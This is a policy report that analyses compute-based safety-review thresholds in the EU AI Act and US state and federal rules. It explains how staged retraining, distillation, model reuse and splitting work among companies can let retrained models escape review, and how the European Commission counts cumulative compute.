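# Thresholds that exempt AI models from safety review, and how retraining can get around them

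## What are review thresholds, and why are some models exempt?

Governments and AI companies increasingly require developers to check powerful AI models for dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, before or while people use them. In this report, "safety review" means any such requirement, from a developer's own assessment with a published report to government approval. Most laws and policies set a review threshold, based on computation, cost, revenue, capability or kind of use, and exempt models below it. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier models, the most advanced ones, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many.

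Review thresholds are easy to apply to a model that a developer builds once and never changes. But developers usually retrain a model, put the result to use, and then retrain it again. A series of changes that are each too small to need a review may produce a model that would have needed one if the developer had built it in a single step.

### How developers make and retrain a model

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training uses data to adjust the parameters so that the model's output improves. The first and usually largest stage, pre-training, teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly.

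Later stages of training shape the model further. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions or a company's legal documents. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, people or a program score the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A developer can also do continued pre-training, which returns to the first method and trains the model on additional general text. "Retraining" means applying any of these methods to a model that already exists.

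Developers routinely retrain models, usually for reasons unrelated to regulation. They may want to correct errors, add recent knowledge, improve a model's programming ability or close a gap in its safeguards. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a given pre-trained model is fine-tuned many times, often by downstream modifiers, the organisations that adapt a model someone else developed.

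### How to estimate training compute

Lawmakers most often measure a model's size by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and the figure is a total, not a speed. For the usual kind of language model a short formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

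Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, explains where the six comes from in *Estimation*. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, which makes six. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the total is multiplied by the number of passes. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

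Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is slightly above the European threshold and about an eighth of the Californian one. If the developer later retrained it on another 500 billion tokens, the same formula gives an additional 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 5% of the original total and, taken alone, far below either threshold.

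The other method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached, which is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, Epoch AI calculates that 2,500 chip-days at 125 trillion operations a second and 30% use come to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Developers have the logs for either calculation, but outsiders often have to guess. Epoch AI's estimates have error ranges from a factor of three in either direction, for well-documented models, to a factor of about 31 where the main inputs are unknown. Even a good outside estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore compatible with a true figure of 3 × 10²⁴ or 3 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler did not think the exact method of measurement was critical, because the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year and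 new models would soon exceed any threshold by a wide margin. That argument is reasonable for the largest new models, but less so for models close to the threshold.

### Exemptions by size, by use and by smallness of change

Size is the most common ground for exemption, and compute is only one way to measure it. California imposes its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A Michigan bill uses spending on computing, with one threshold for a single model and another for everything the developer trained in the past twelve months. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic builds on a framework that would cover only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Unlike compute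 and training cost, revenue and research spending are properties of the company rather than the model, so a rule based on them can cover or exempt the same model depending on who owns it.

The main argument for exempting small models is that small developers cannot afford review. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million, against $7 million for 10²⁵, so a compute threshold roughly separates developers by wealth and exempts start-ups and universities. But the amount of computation a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years, so a fixed threshold will apply to poorer developers each year unless it is raised.

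Reviewers are scarce as well. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites Epoch AI's count for May 2026 of three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Epoch AI's database holds only publicly announced models whose compute outsiders can estimate, so the count of three is probably too low. Epoch AI has also projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The US government's centre for testing new models is too small to examine every model in circulation. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and no permanent head, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

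Companies also want to know in advance whether a rule applies to them. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize compute as a measure, but as lawyers who advise technology companies they accept the need for bright lines, because a test with several qualitative parts would leave too much uncertainty. The usual objection to compute thresholds is that small models can be dangerous too. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave that as a reason for vetoing S.B. 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024. European law addresses the objection in part by letting officials bring a model under its rules even if it falls below the threshold. Defenders of compute thresholds make fairly modest claims for them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), for example, treats compute as an initial filter for closer scrutiny and bases the weightier decisions on measures of capability and risk.

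Other exemptions depend on what the developer does with the model. Some duties begin only at release, so they don't cover research versions or models in internal deployment (real work inside the developer's own organisation). The argument for this is that developers need freedom to experiment. CSIS describes DeepSeek-R1 as the product of hundreds of experiments before a final training run. If the developer had needed clearance to run each experimental version, research would have stopped, and so would safety testing, which requires running the model. A model inside the laboratory also reaches fewer people, and outsiders cannot misuse it unless they steal it or break in. These arguments are persuasive for a short experiment, but much less so once hundreds of employees, or automated agents, rely on the model every day. Legislators have set different limits on this exemption. *Beyond Training*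 (Ansari, 2026), citing work by Pistillo, reports that the EU's AI Act does cover internal deployment, with narrow exceptions.

The exemption that matters most for retraining covers small changes to a model already on the market. Heim and Koessler give the practical case for it. If every fine-tuned version needed a new compute measurement, report and evaluations, the burden on each developer would be extreme, and the regulator would have to deal with many more downstream modifiers. They add that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Those figures describe models from 2024 and earlier and may not reflect current practice.

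Even for those models, the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The same paper cites estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A change that is tiny by the law's measure can therefore greatly increase what a model can do. For this reason, Heim and Koessler want developers to repeat capability evaluations periodically, and whenever the improved versions amount to a new model family. This is sensible, but it requires deciding what counts as a new family.

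### What a model above the line has to undergo

At present, an exemption mostly spares a developer paperwork and self-assessment. CSIS finds that American and international rules commonly require developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. The EU's AI Act adds incident reporting and cybersecurity requirements for the largest models, and lets developers carry out the model evaluations themselves. California and New York leave outside evaluation optional. Illinois will require it through annual audits starting in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally wary of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

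Requirements to get AI models approved before release are still mostly proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that were before Congress in early December 2026. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, though it too would let the government block dangerous models. The White House has a framework for testing frontier models, but it is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had not published it.

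In practice, the American government has had more power than its statutes suggest. When OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, its chief executive told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The same month, the administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, though the Commerce Department later lifted the order (CNA, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*). The government intervened case by case, without a published threshold that developers could use to predict when it would step in.

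Under self-assessment, the developer is normally the first to calculate its training compute and decide whether a new version counts as a new model. If it concludes that no duty applies, there may be no filing for an official to check.

### Why a sharp line gives a reason to stay below it

A developer bears the full cost of review as soon as a model crosses the threshold. Suppose that a review costs $3 million, including staff time and delay, and that each additional 1% of training beyond the threshold would bring in $500,000. Exceeding the threshold by less than 6% would then earn the developer less than stopping just short of it. A developer planning to exceed it by 50% would still go ahead and accept the review. The incentive to stay below the threshold therefore affects only plans that would exceed it slightly, though it affects more of them as review becomes more expensive. A self-written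 report costs little compared with a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, so the incentive is probably weak at present for most developers of the largest models. Requiring a licence that took several months to obtain would make it stronger.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn fear that developers will train only up to the threshold and sell models that are more error-prone than necessary. Heim and Koessler answer that compute is hard to cheat on because, with a given method, a developer who trains less gets a less capable and probably less dangerous model. This is convincing for a single training run, but it assumes that the count includes all the training that went into the model. If the law disregards later retraining, or counts each round separately, a developer can stay under the threshold without giving up capability.

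A developer can end up below a threshold through evasion, avoidance or innocent change. Evasion means hiding or falsifying facts, as when a developer's logs show 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but its report to the regulator gives 0.9 × 10²⁵. Avoidance means arranging true facts so that the rule does not apply. A developer might stop a run at 0.99 × 10²⁵ because of the threshold, or divide one planned upgrade into four releases so that none counts as a large change, and still report every figure accurately. Innocent change is ordinary engineering that happens to fall outside the rule. A developer might stop the same run because it ran out of useful data, or release the upgrade in four parts because customers wanted the first part early. Heim and Koessler include better algorithms in this category because they consider reaching the same capability with less compute to be natural progress, not circumvention.

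An inspector with access to the logs can detect evasion. Avoidance and innocent change may leave identical logs, however, and an inspector can distinguish them only with evidence of purpose, such as internal messages or a plan that mentions the threshold. A regulator needs that evidence to punish avoidance, but can get the model reviewed without it by writing a rule that adds up the changes whatever the reason for them. Such a rule largely burdens developers who were not trying to avoid review, including those who retrain a model to repair a safety fault and would have to wait for a review before releasing the repair.

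## How can repeated retraining take a model past a threshold without a review?

If the rule for counting compute leaves out some of a model's training, a developer can retrain the model past the threshold without a review, even if every figure the developer reports is correct.

### One model under three counting rules

Suppose a hypothetical developer has trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a country that reviews models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The model is 10% below the threshold, so it needs no review, and the developer now wants to improve it by retraining. Real laws differ in how they count compute, but three simple counting rules give very different results in this case.

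If a rule compares each training run separately with the threshold, the developer can repeatedly add another 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP without a review, because no single run exceeds 10²⁵. After nine such rounds, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine times the threshold.

Suppose instead that the law exempts any change that uses less than a third of the compute already spent on the model, and that each new version becomes the reference for the next change (a resetting reference). The permitted change then grows with the model. The first round can add almost 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the second almost 4 × 10²⁴, and each round multiplies the total by almost 4/3. Since (4/3)⁸ is about 9.99, eight rounds increase the total nearly tenfold. The table gives the upper limits, which the developer stays just below.

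| Round | Compute added (10²⁴ FLOP) | Total so far (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | – | 9.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 28.4 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 37.9 |
| 6 | 12.6 | 50.6 |
| 7 | 16.9 | 67.4 |
| 8 | 22.5 | 89.9 |

A rule that adds up all compute from the beginning would require a review during the first round, once the retraining passed 10²⁴ FLOP, about 11% of the original run's compute.

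Lowering the limit on each change would slow the growth but not stop it. With a limit of one sixth, a tenfold increase would take fifteen rounds instead of eight. Combining the one-third limit with the test of each run would not stop it either. The sixth round in the table exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP by itself and would need a review, but the developer could avoid one by switching at that point to equal steps of slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

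Retraining in steps doesn't save computation. The developer still needs about 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of retraining, which would cost roughly $57 million at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler assumed. The result may also be weaker than a model planned at that scale from the start. Developers usually increase a model's parameters and training data in proportion, so compute rises with the square of the number of parameters, and ten times the compute calls for about three times the parameters. A developer that keeps the original architecture therefore trains a smaller model for longer than is usual at that scale.

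The one-third limit resembles the European Commission's indicative threshold for downstream modifiers, which is also a third. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Commission's guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications add up. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total in case they do.

### Four techniques that a compute count can miss

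The example so far assumes that a given amount of compute always produces about the same capability. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four techniques that weaken this assumption. They favour compute thresholds and want to repair them, and they compared the techniques with the EU's AI Act, California's vetoed S.B. 1047 and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked. Their estimates rest on experiments from before 2025, many on small models, and they acknowledge that most of those experiments were not designed to measure compute savings.

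The concern about fine-tuning is that a developer could continue training an existing model on general data, with enough compute to amount to building a new one. Ordinary fine-tuning takes little compute and is not the concern. The American order did not specify whether the compute used for continued training counted. The California bill would apparently have counted it only if the original model was already above 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model that started lower could have been fine-tuned a great deal without coming under the bill.

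Fine-tuning does not save compute in the way the other techniques do, so Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the smallest amount that makes a measurable difference. They use a published scaling law that relates training compute to a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text. Under that law, reducing the loss by 2%, about the smallest fall that stands out from random variation, takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times as much compute. They round the 14.4% increase up to 15% and propose that regulators count fine-tuning that uses more than that share of the original compute. However, the calculation treats fine-tuning as more of the same training, and their own examples suggest that this is too simple. Fine-tuning the Bloomz, Flan and Minerva families took less than 10% of the original compute but had a considerable effect, especially on narrow tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite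 a method that drastically improved performance with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

**Model reuse.** A developer can also use an old model to help train a new one. In knowledge distillation, the best-known form, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Kickstarting and reincarnation, which come from reinforcement learning, use previously trained agents to speed up the training of a new one. If regulators count only the student's training, they leave out the teacher's, which is the source of much of the student's ability. The developer might even train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos note that this depends on whether the authorities check for unreleased models.

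They put the saving from reuse at up to tenfold. Kickstarted agents reached the level of agents trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. Reincarnated agents needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match their predecessors, but only two to five times less to surpass them. For distillation, the tenfold figure comes largely from comparing the size of students with that of their teachers, which doesn't show how much compute an equally good model would have needed without a teacher. In the distillation paper's one comparison of that kind, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Even this smaller saving is more than enough to matter near a threshold, since a student trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like an ordinary model trained with 2.25 × 10²⁵.

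Distillation has become routine. Epoch AI cites Meta, which trained its smaller Llama 4 models by distilling a larger one called Behemoth. Developers also train models on text written by other models. Training for phi-4 relied unusually heavily on such synthetic data, and generating it took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. The EU's AI Act counts this compute, but the American order did not, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its own estimates. Laws also tend to omit the compute used for reward models, which are separate models that score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

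In **model expansion**, a developer adds new parameters to a small trained model and trains the combination, which learns faster than a large model trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this reduces the compute needed by 20% to 76%. A developer that used 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore obtain a model that would otherwise have required between 1.25 × 10²⁵ and 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The studies behind these figures used models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards, and the 76% comes from an image model. It is unclear whether reductions this large persist near 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding the original model's compute to that of the expansion, as EU law probably requires, would bring in models whose combined total exceeds the threshold, but not those that expansion keeps below it by reducing the compute they need.

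**More computation at the time of use.** A developer can leave the model unchanged and let it work longer on each request, such as by reasoning at greater length or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per request can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. The benefit then levels off for most tasks, but it continues in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times the computation per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. None of this extra computation counts as training compute, because it happens after training. The main restraint is cost. Unlike training, the extra computation must be paid for on every request, and Pistillo and Villalobos concede that this may make the technique unattractive as a way around the law.

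Giving a model better tools has a similar effect and costs less. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 performs much better with tools, even though they add nothing to its training compute.

### How much capability does recent retraining buy?

Pistillo and Villalobos made their estimates when companies had just begun to train models to reason at length. Later evidence suggests that a small amount of reinforcement learning can improve a model far more than the same amount of pre-training.

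Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 50% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, while o1 at its highest setting scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the additional training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, although OpenAI has not published the figure or said exactly how the models are related. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the gain from early reasoning models on three science and mathematics benchmarks was about the same as the gain from ten times more pre-training.

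If the hypothetical developer in the example above improved its model in the same way, its total training compute would rise from 9 × 10²⁴ to at most 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even the strictest rule, which adds up all training, would not require a review, although on some benchmarks the model might perform as if it had been trained with nearly ten times the compute. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) similarly warns that the 10²⁵ cutoff in European law may fail to capture what makes reasoning models capable.

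Training accounts for only part of the improvement, however. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and found that reinforcement learning noticeably improved performance when both reasoned for the same length. Performance improved much more when the newer model reasoned about 30 times longer, which it had learned to do productively. Retraining and extra computation at the time of use therefore reinforce each other, and adding their separate savings would count some of the benefit twice.

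It is also hard to tell how much compute the retraining took. DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose from about 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that this took 20% as much compute as pre-training the base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75%. A rule that counted only retraining above 15% would therefore cover R1-Zero under Epoch AI's estimate but not under the paper's. The estimates differ this much even though DeepSeek had published far more about its training than most developers do.

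#### Why the gains diminish, and how developers restore them

Early gains of this kind do not continue indefinitely. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on reinforcement learning experiments and found that performance followed an S-shaped curve:

gain = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the highest score the method can reach, and C is the compute used. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, using C_mid brings half the gain, three times as much brings 75%, and nine times as much brings 90%. A developer that repeats the same kind of retraining will therefore soon gain little from more compute.

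But the ceiling depends on the method. In one experiment, changing the numerical precision of the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer that improves its method between rounds can start the next round on a higher curve, and the change won't show up in a compute total. Even with a fixed method, the same total can be used in different ways. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides compute into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the results, and recommends that researchers report each part.

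Ord expects that reinforcement learning will stop delivering large gains for little added compute. From OpenAI's published charts, he estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more computation per request takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Such increases were feasible at first because developers started from almost nothing. In his illustration, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training figure. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached parity between the two by July 2025. If Ord is right, a compute threshold is least reliable while reinforcement learning is a small share of total compute, and becomes more reliable as that share grows, provided that the law counts reinforcement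 learning compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the steepness of Ord's estimate. He had to read slopes from a few points on charts without proper scales, and newer algorithms have more than doubled the slope in smaller experiments. The objection is reasonable, but both sides accept that the early gains take little compute, and they mainly disagree about how long such gains last. The article also tempers the case for distillation, since heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

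#### What pre-training still determines

The original training still matters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best scores models reach after post-training rise quite consistently with their pre-training compute. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), which tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, larger models outperformed smaller ones after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Pre-training compute is therefore still a useful indicator of how capable a model could become, but a poor indicator of how much a particular developer has already improved it.

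A developer that spends a large share of its compute on retraining is not necessarily avoiding review. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculates that the best use of a fixed budget gives about 20% to reinforcement learning for a model of 50 million parameters and about 28% for one of 680 million. These amounts equal 25% and 39% of the pre-training compute, so only the larger model exceeds one third. Both models are very small, and the trend may not hold for larger ones. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls, while pre-training keeps the largest share throughout.

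Commercial practice can differ greatly from these proportions. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the model's compute went into additional training. If that figure is right, Composer 2.5 took about 6.7 times as much compute as its base. Seven rounds of retraining, each just below a one-third limit, could also have reached that total. Cursor trained the previous version by continuing pre-training on a code-heavy mixture and then using large-scale reinforcement learning, according to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*.

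The largest developers have also relied on retraining. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. Epoch AI says in *AI software progress* that GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI did not expect GPT-6 to repeat this, but GPT-5 shows that a developer's newer flagship can have a lower compute total than an older model.

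### Dividing the work and relabelling the result

Even if everyone measures compute accurately, a model can escape review because of how a law defines the developer or the model. Suppose that one company trains the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model from the example, and two sister companies then retrain it one after the other, each using 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The final model has taken 1.48 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but no company has used more than 10²⁵, so none has crossed the threshold unless the law counts the model's earlier training or adds together the compute of related companies. Dividing a business among affiliates can also avoid a threshold based on revenue. Three affiliates that each earn $200 million a year would all fall below a $500 million limit that their parent would exceed.

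Unrelated companies produce the same result without intending to. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, notes that the European law assumes a largely linear chain from model to product to user, but in practice many companies build on one another's models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company whose changes turn a product into a high-risk system may become its legal provider and take on the duties of one. For smaller changes to general-purpose models, however, Orrick finds it unclear who must keep the documentation up to date. Responsibility seems to remain with the original developer, but the company making the changes has no legal duty to tell that developer what it changed.

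Outsiders may not be told which base a model was built on. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor did not mention Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2, its first model on the Kimi base, and that the connection became public only after Kimi employees investigated. A Cursor co-founder called the omission a mistake. Nothing suggests that it was related to review thresholds, but a regulator who did not know about the base would have missed about a quarter of the pre-training.

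If a law requires review of new models but not updates, a developer that classifies its own releases can avoid review by calling a heavily retrained model an update. It is often unclear whether a release is a new model or an update. Cursor, for example, says that it trains Composer on live user interactions and ships an improved version several times a day. Consecutive versions presumably differ very little, but the differences can accumulate over months.

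Even the amount of training between two releases can be hard to define. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, rather than from Composer 2 itself, and trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. A regulator could compare Composer 2.5 with the Kimi base and find an enormous change, but there is no agreed way to calculate how much it differs from Composer 2. Cursor also used earlier versions of Composer to set up training environments for later ones, so the newer model probably benefited from some of the older model's training without that training being counted in its compute total.

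## When do AI laws and bills treat a retrained model as new?

Applying a law to retrained models requires deciding whether retraining compute counts towards the threshold, which earlier version changes are measured against, who judges whether a change is substantial, and what the developer must then do. The European Union has answered these questions in the most detail. California lets developers answer the most important ones, and US federal bills would let regulators answer at least some of them.

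### How the EU counts a developer's own retraining

Article 51 of the AI Act sets the systemic-risk threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of "cumulative" training compute. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in that total. Retraining therefore counts in principle, but neither passage specifies when a retrained model becomes a new model with its own compute total.

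The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. For the original developer, a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. Anything the developer later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same life cycle and doesn't create a new model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

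This approach adds up all of a developer's compute from the beginning, so the developer gains nothing by dividing its retraining into steps. The Commission expects developers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's life cycle. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that they will reach it.

The developer of a model above the threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. The EU therefore doesn't have to decide whether each retrained version is new. But the guidelines don't define the intervals or the key decisions, so no round of retraining automatically requires a full reassessment.

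Recital 111 also gives developers a possible argument against counting later retraining, because it refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment". A developer that crossed the threshold by retraining a model already on the market could argue that the additional compute came after deployment. The obvious reply is that the developer has not yet deployed the retrained version, but this is difficult for the Commission to argue because it treats all the versions as one model. The instruction to keep monitoring compute shows that the Commission intends to count compute from later retraining, although a court might disagree.

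#### What the total includes and leaves out

The European Commission asks developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A developer that generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. A developer that merges existing models, or starts a new training run from an old model's parameters, must also count the compute that produced those parameters, even if it retrains the model heavily and calls the result new.

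When a model is distilled from another, the compute used to train the teacher does not count toward the student's total. Developers can also leave out the compute for reward models, safety evaluations, failed experiments and publicly accessible synthetic data. The Commission excludes the compute for this synthetic data because the data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Taken literally, though, the exclusion would let a developer lower its total by publishing its own synthetic data. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and another quarter of that amount to generate data, the proportion reported for phi-4, its total would be about 1.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Publishing the data would reduce the total to 9 × 10²⁴. Few developers would give valuable data to competitors just to lower their totals, but one that already planned to publish would benefit.

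Developers' estimates also need only be accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵. For a model this close to the threshold, the permitted error can exceed the compute used in a round of retraining.

#### Exemptions, enforcement and older models

A developer above the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and safeguards it has added or plans to add are not valid grounds for exemption. If the Commission agrees, the developer must notify it again when any of the facts behind the decision change substantially. This in effect sets a fixed reference, because the comparison is with the facts when the Commission granted the exemption, not with the latest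 version. Several modest improvements in benchmark scores could therefore add up to a substantial change. But the rule applies only to developers that have already notified the Commission, and they must recognise the change themselves.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This is the EU's main way of dealing with retraining that adds a lot of capability with little compute. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, run its own evaluations and require a developer to recall a model. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, has relied mainly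 on technical discussions with companies. It expects to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) originally proposed treating a developer's own retrained model as distinct if the retraining used more than a third of the relevant threshold, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for systemic risk. The developer would then have had to carry out a separate risk assessment for that model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the final version applies the one-third test only to downstream actors. The draft would have given developers a clearer signal to start a new assessment, but the final approach is harder to avoid by splitting retraining into smaller rounds. Under the draft, developers could have avoided a new assessment with rounds of 2.9 × 10²⁴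 FLOP, unless the AI Office added the rounds together.

Treating all versions as one model can also delay compliance for new versions of old models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the European Commission applies this extension throughout a model's life cycle. A version released in 2026 could benefit if it was built on a base from 2024. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, OpenAI could argue that GPT-5 qualifies, even though it came out just after the rules began to apply. Until the extension ends, it favours developers that retrain old models over those that train new ones.

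### When a downstream modifier becomes responsible

When another organisation retrains a model, the Commission treats that organisation as the modified model's provider, the AI Act's term for the company legally responsible for a model, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is that the retraining used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that means more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

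The European Commission chose a fraction because training on the same additional data takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed compute threshold, a company that retrained a large model on a set of documents could become a provider while one that retrained a small model on the same documents did not. This is a reasonable argument about equal treatment, but a fraction allows very large amounts of unreviewed retraining on the largest models. A company could use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to retrain a model that originally took 10²⁶ and remain below one third. Training a model from scratch with the same compute would use three times the systemic-risk threshold.

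In 2025, the one-third criterion had little practical effect. The European Commission expected few modifications to meet it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reported that no publicly available model exceeded even the lower limits in the draft. Since then, by Cursor's own figure, the additional training for Composer 2.5 has taken about 5.7 times the compute used to train the Kimi base, or 17 times the one-third limit. Cursor might still argue that a programming model isn't general-purpose. The AI Office's draft gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might not qualify.

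Smaller changes are harder to classify. The guidelines call one third an indicative criterion, so a company that makes a model much more capable with less compute could still be treated as a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is stricter about the number, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. The difference matters for reasoning models. If Epoch AI is right that o1 took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, an outside company could have made the same improvement and stayed well below one third. Most companies will probably follow the number, because it is the only part of the test they can calculate in advance.

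#### When the original compute is unknown

Those who modify a model often do not know how much compute the original developer used. Developers must keep the figure in their technical documentation, but that documentation goes to the authorities, on request. The European Commission does not list training compute among the information that developers must give to companies building on their models.

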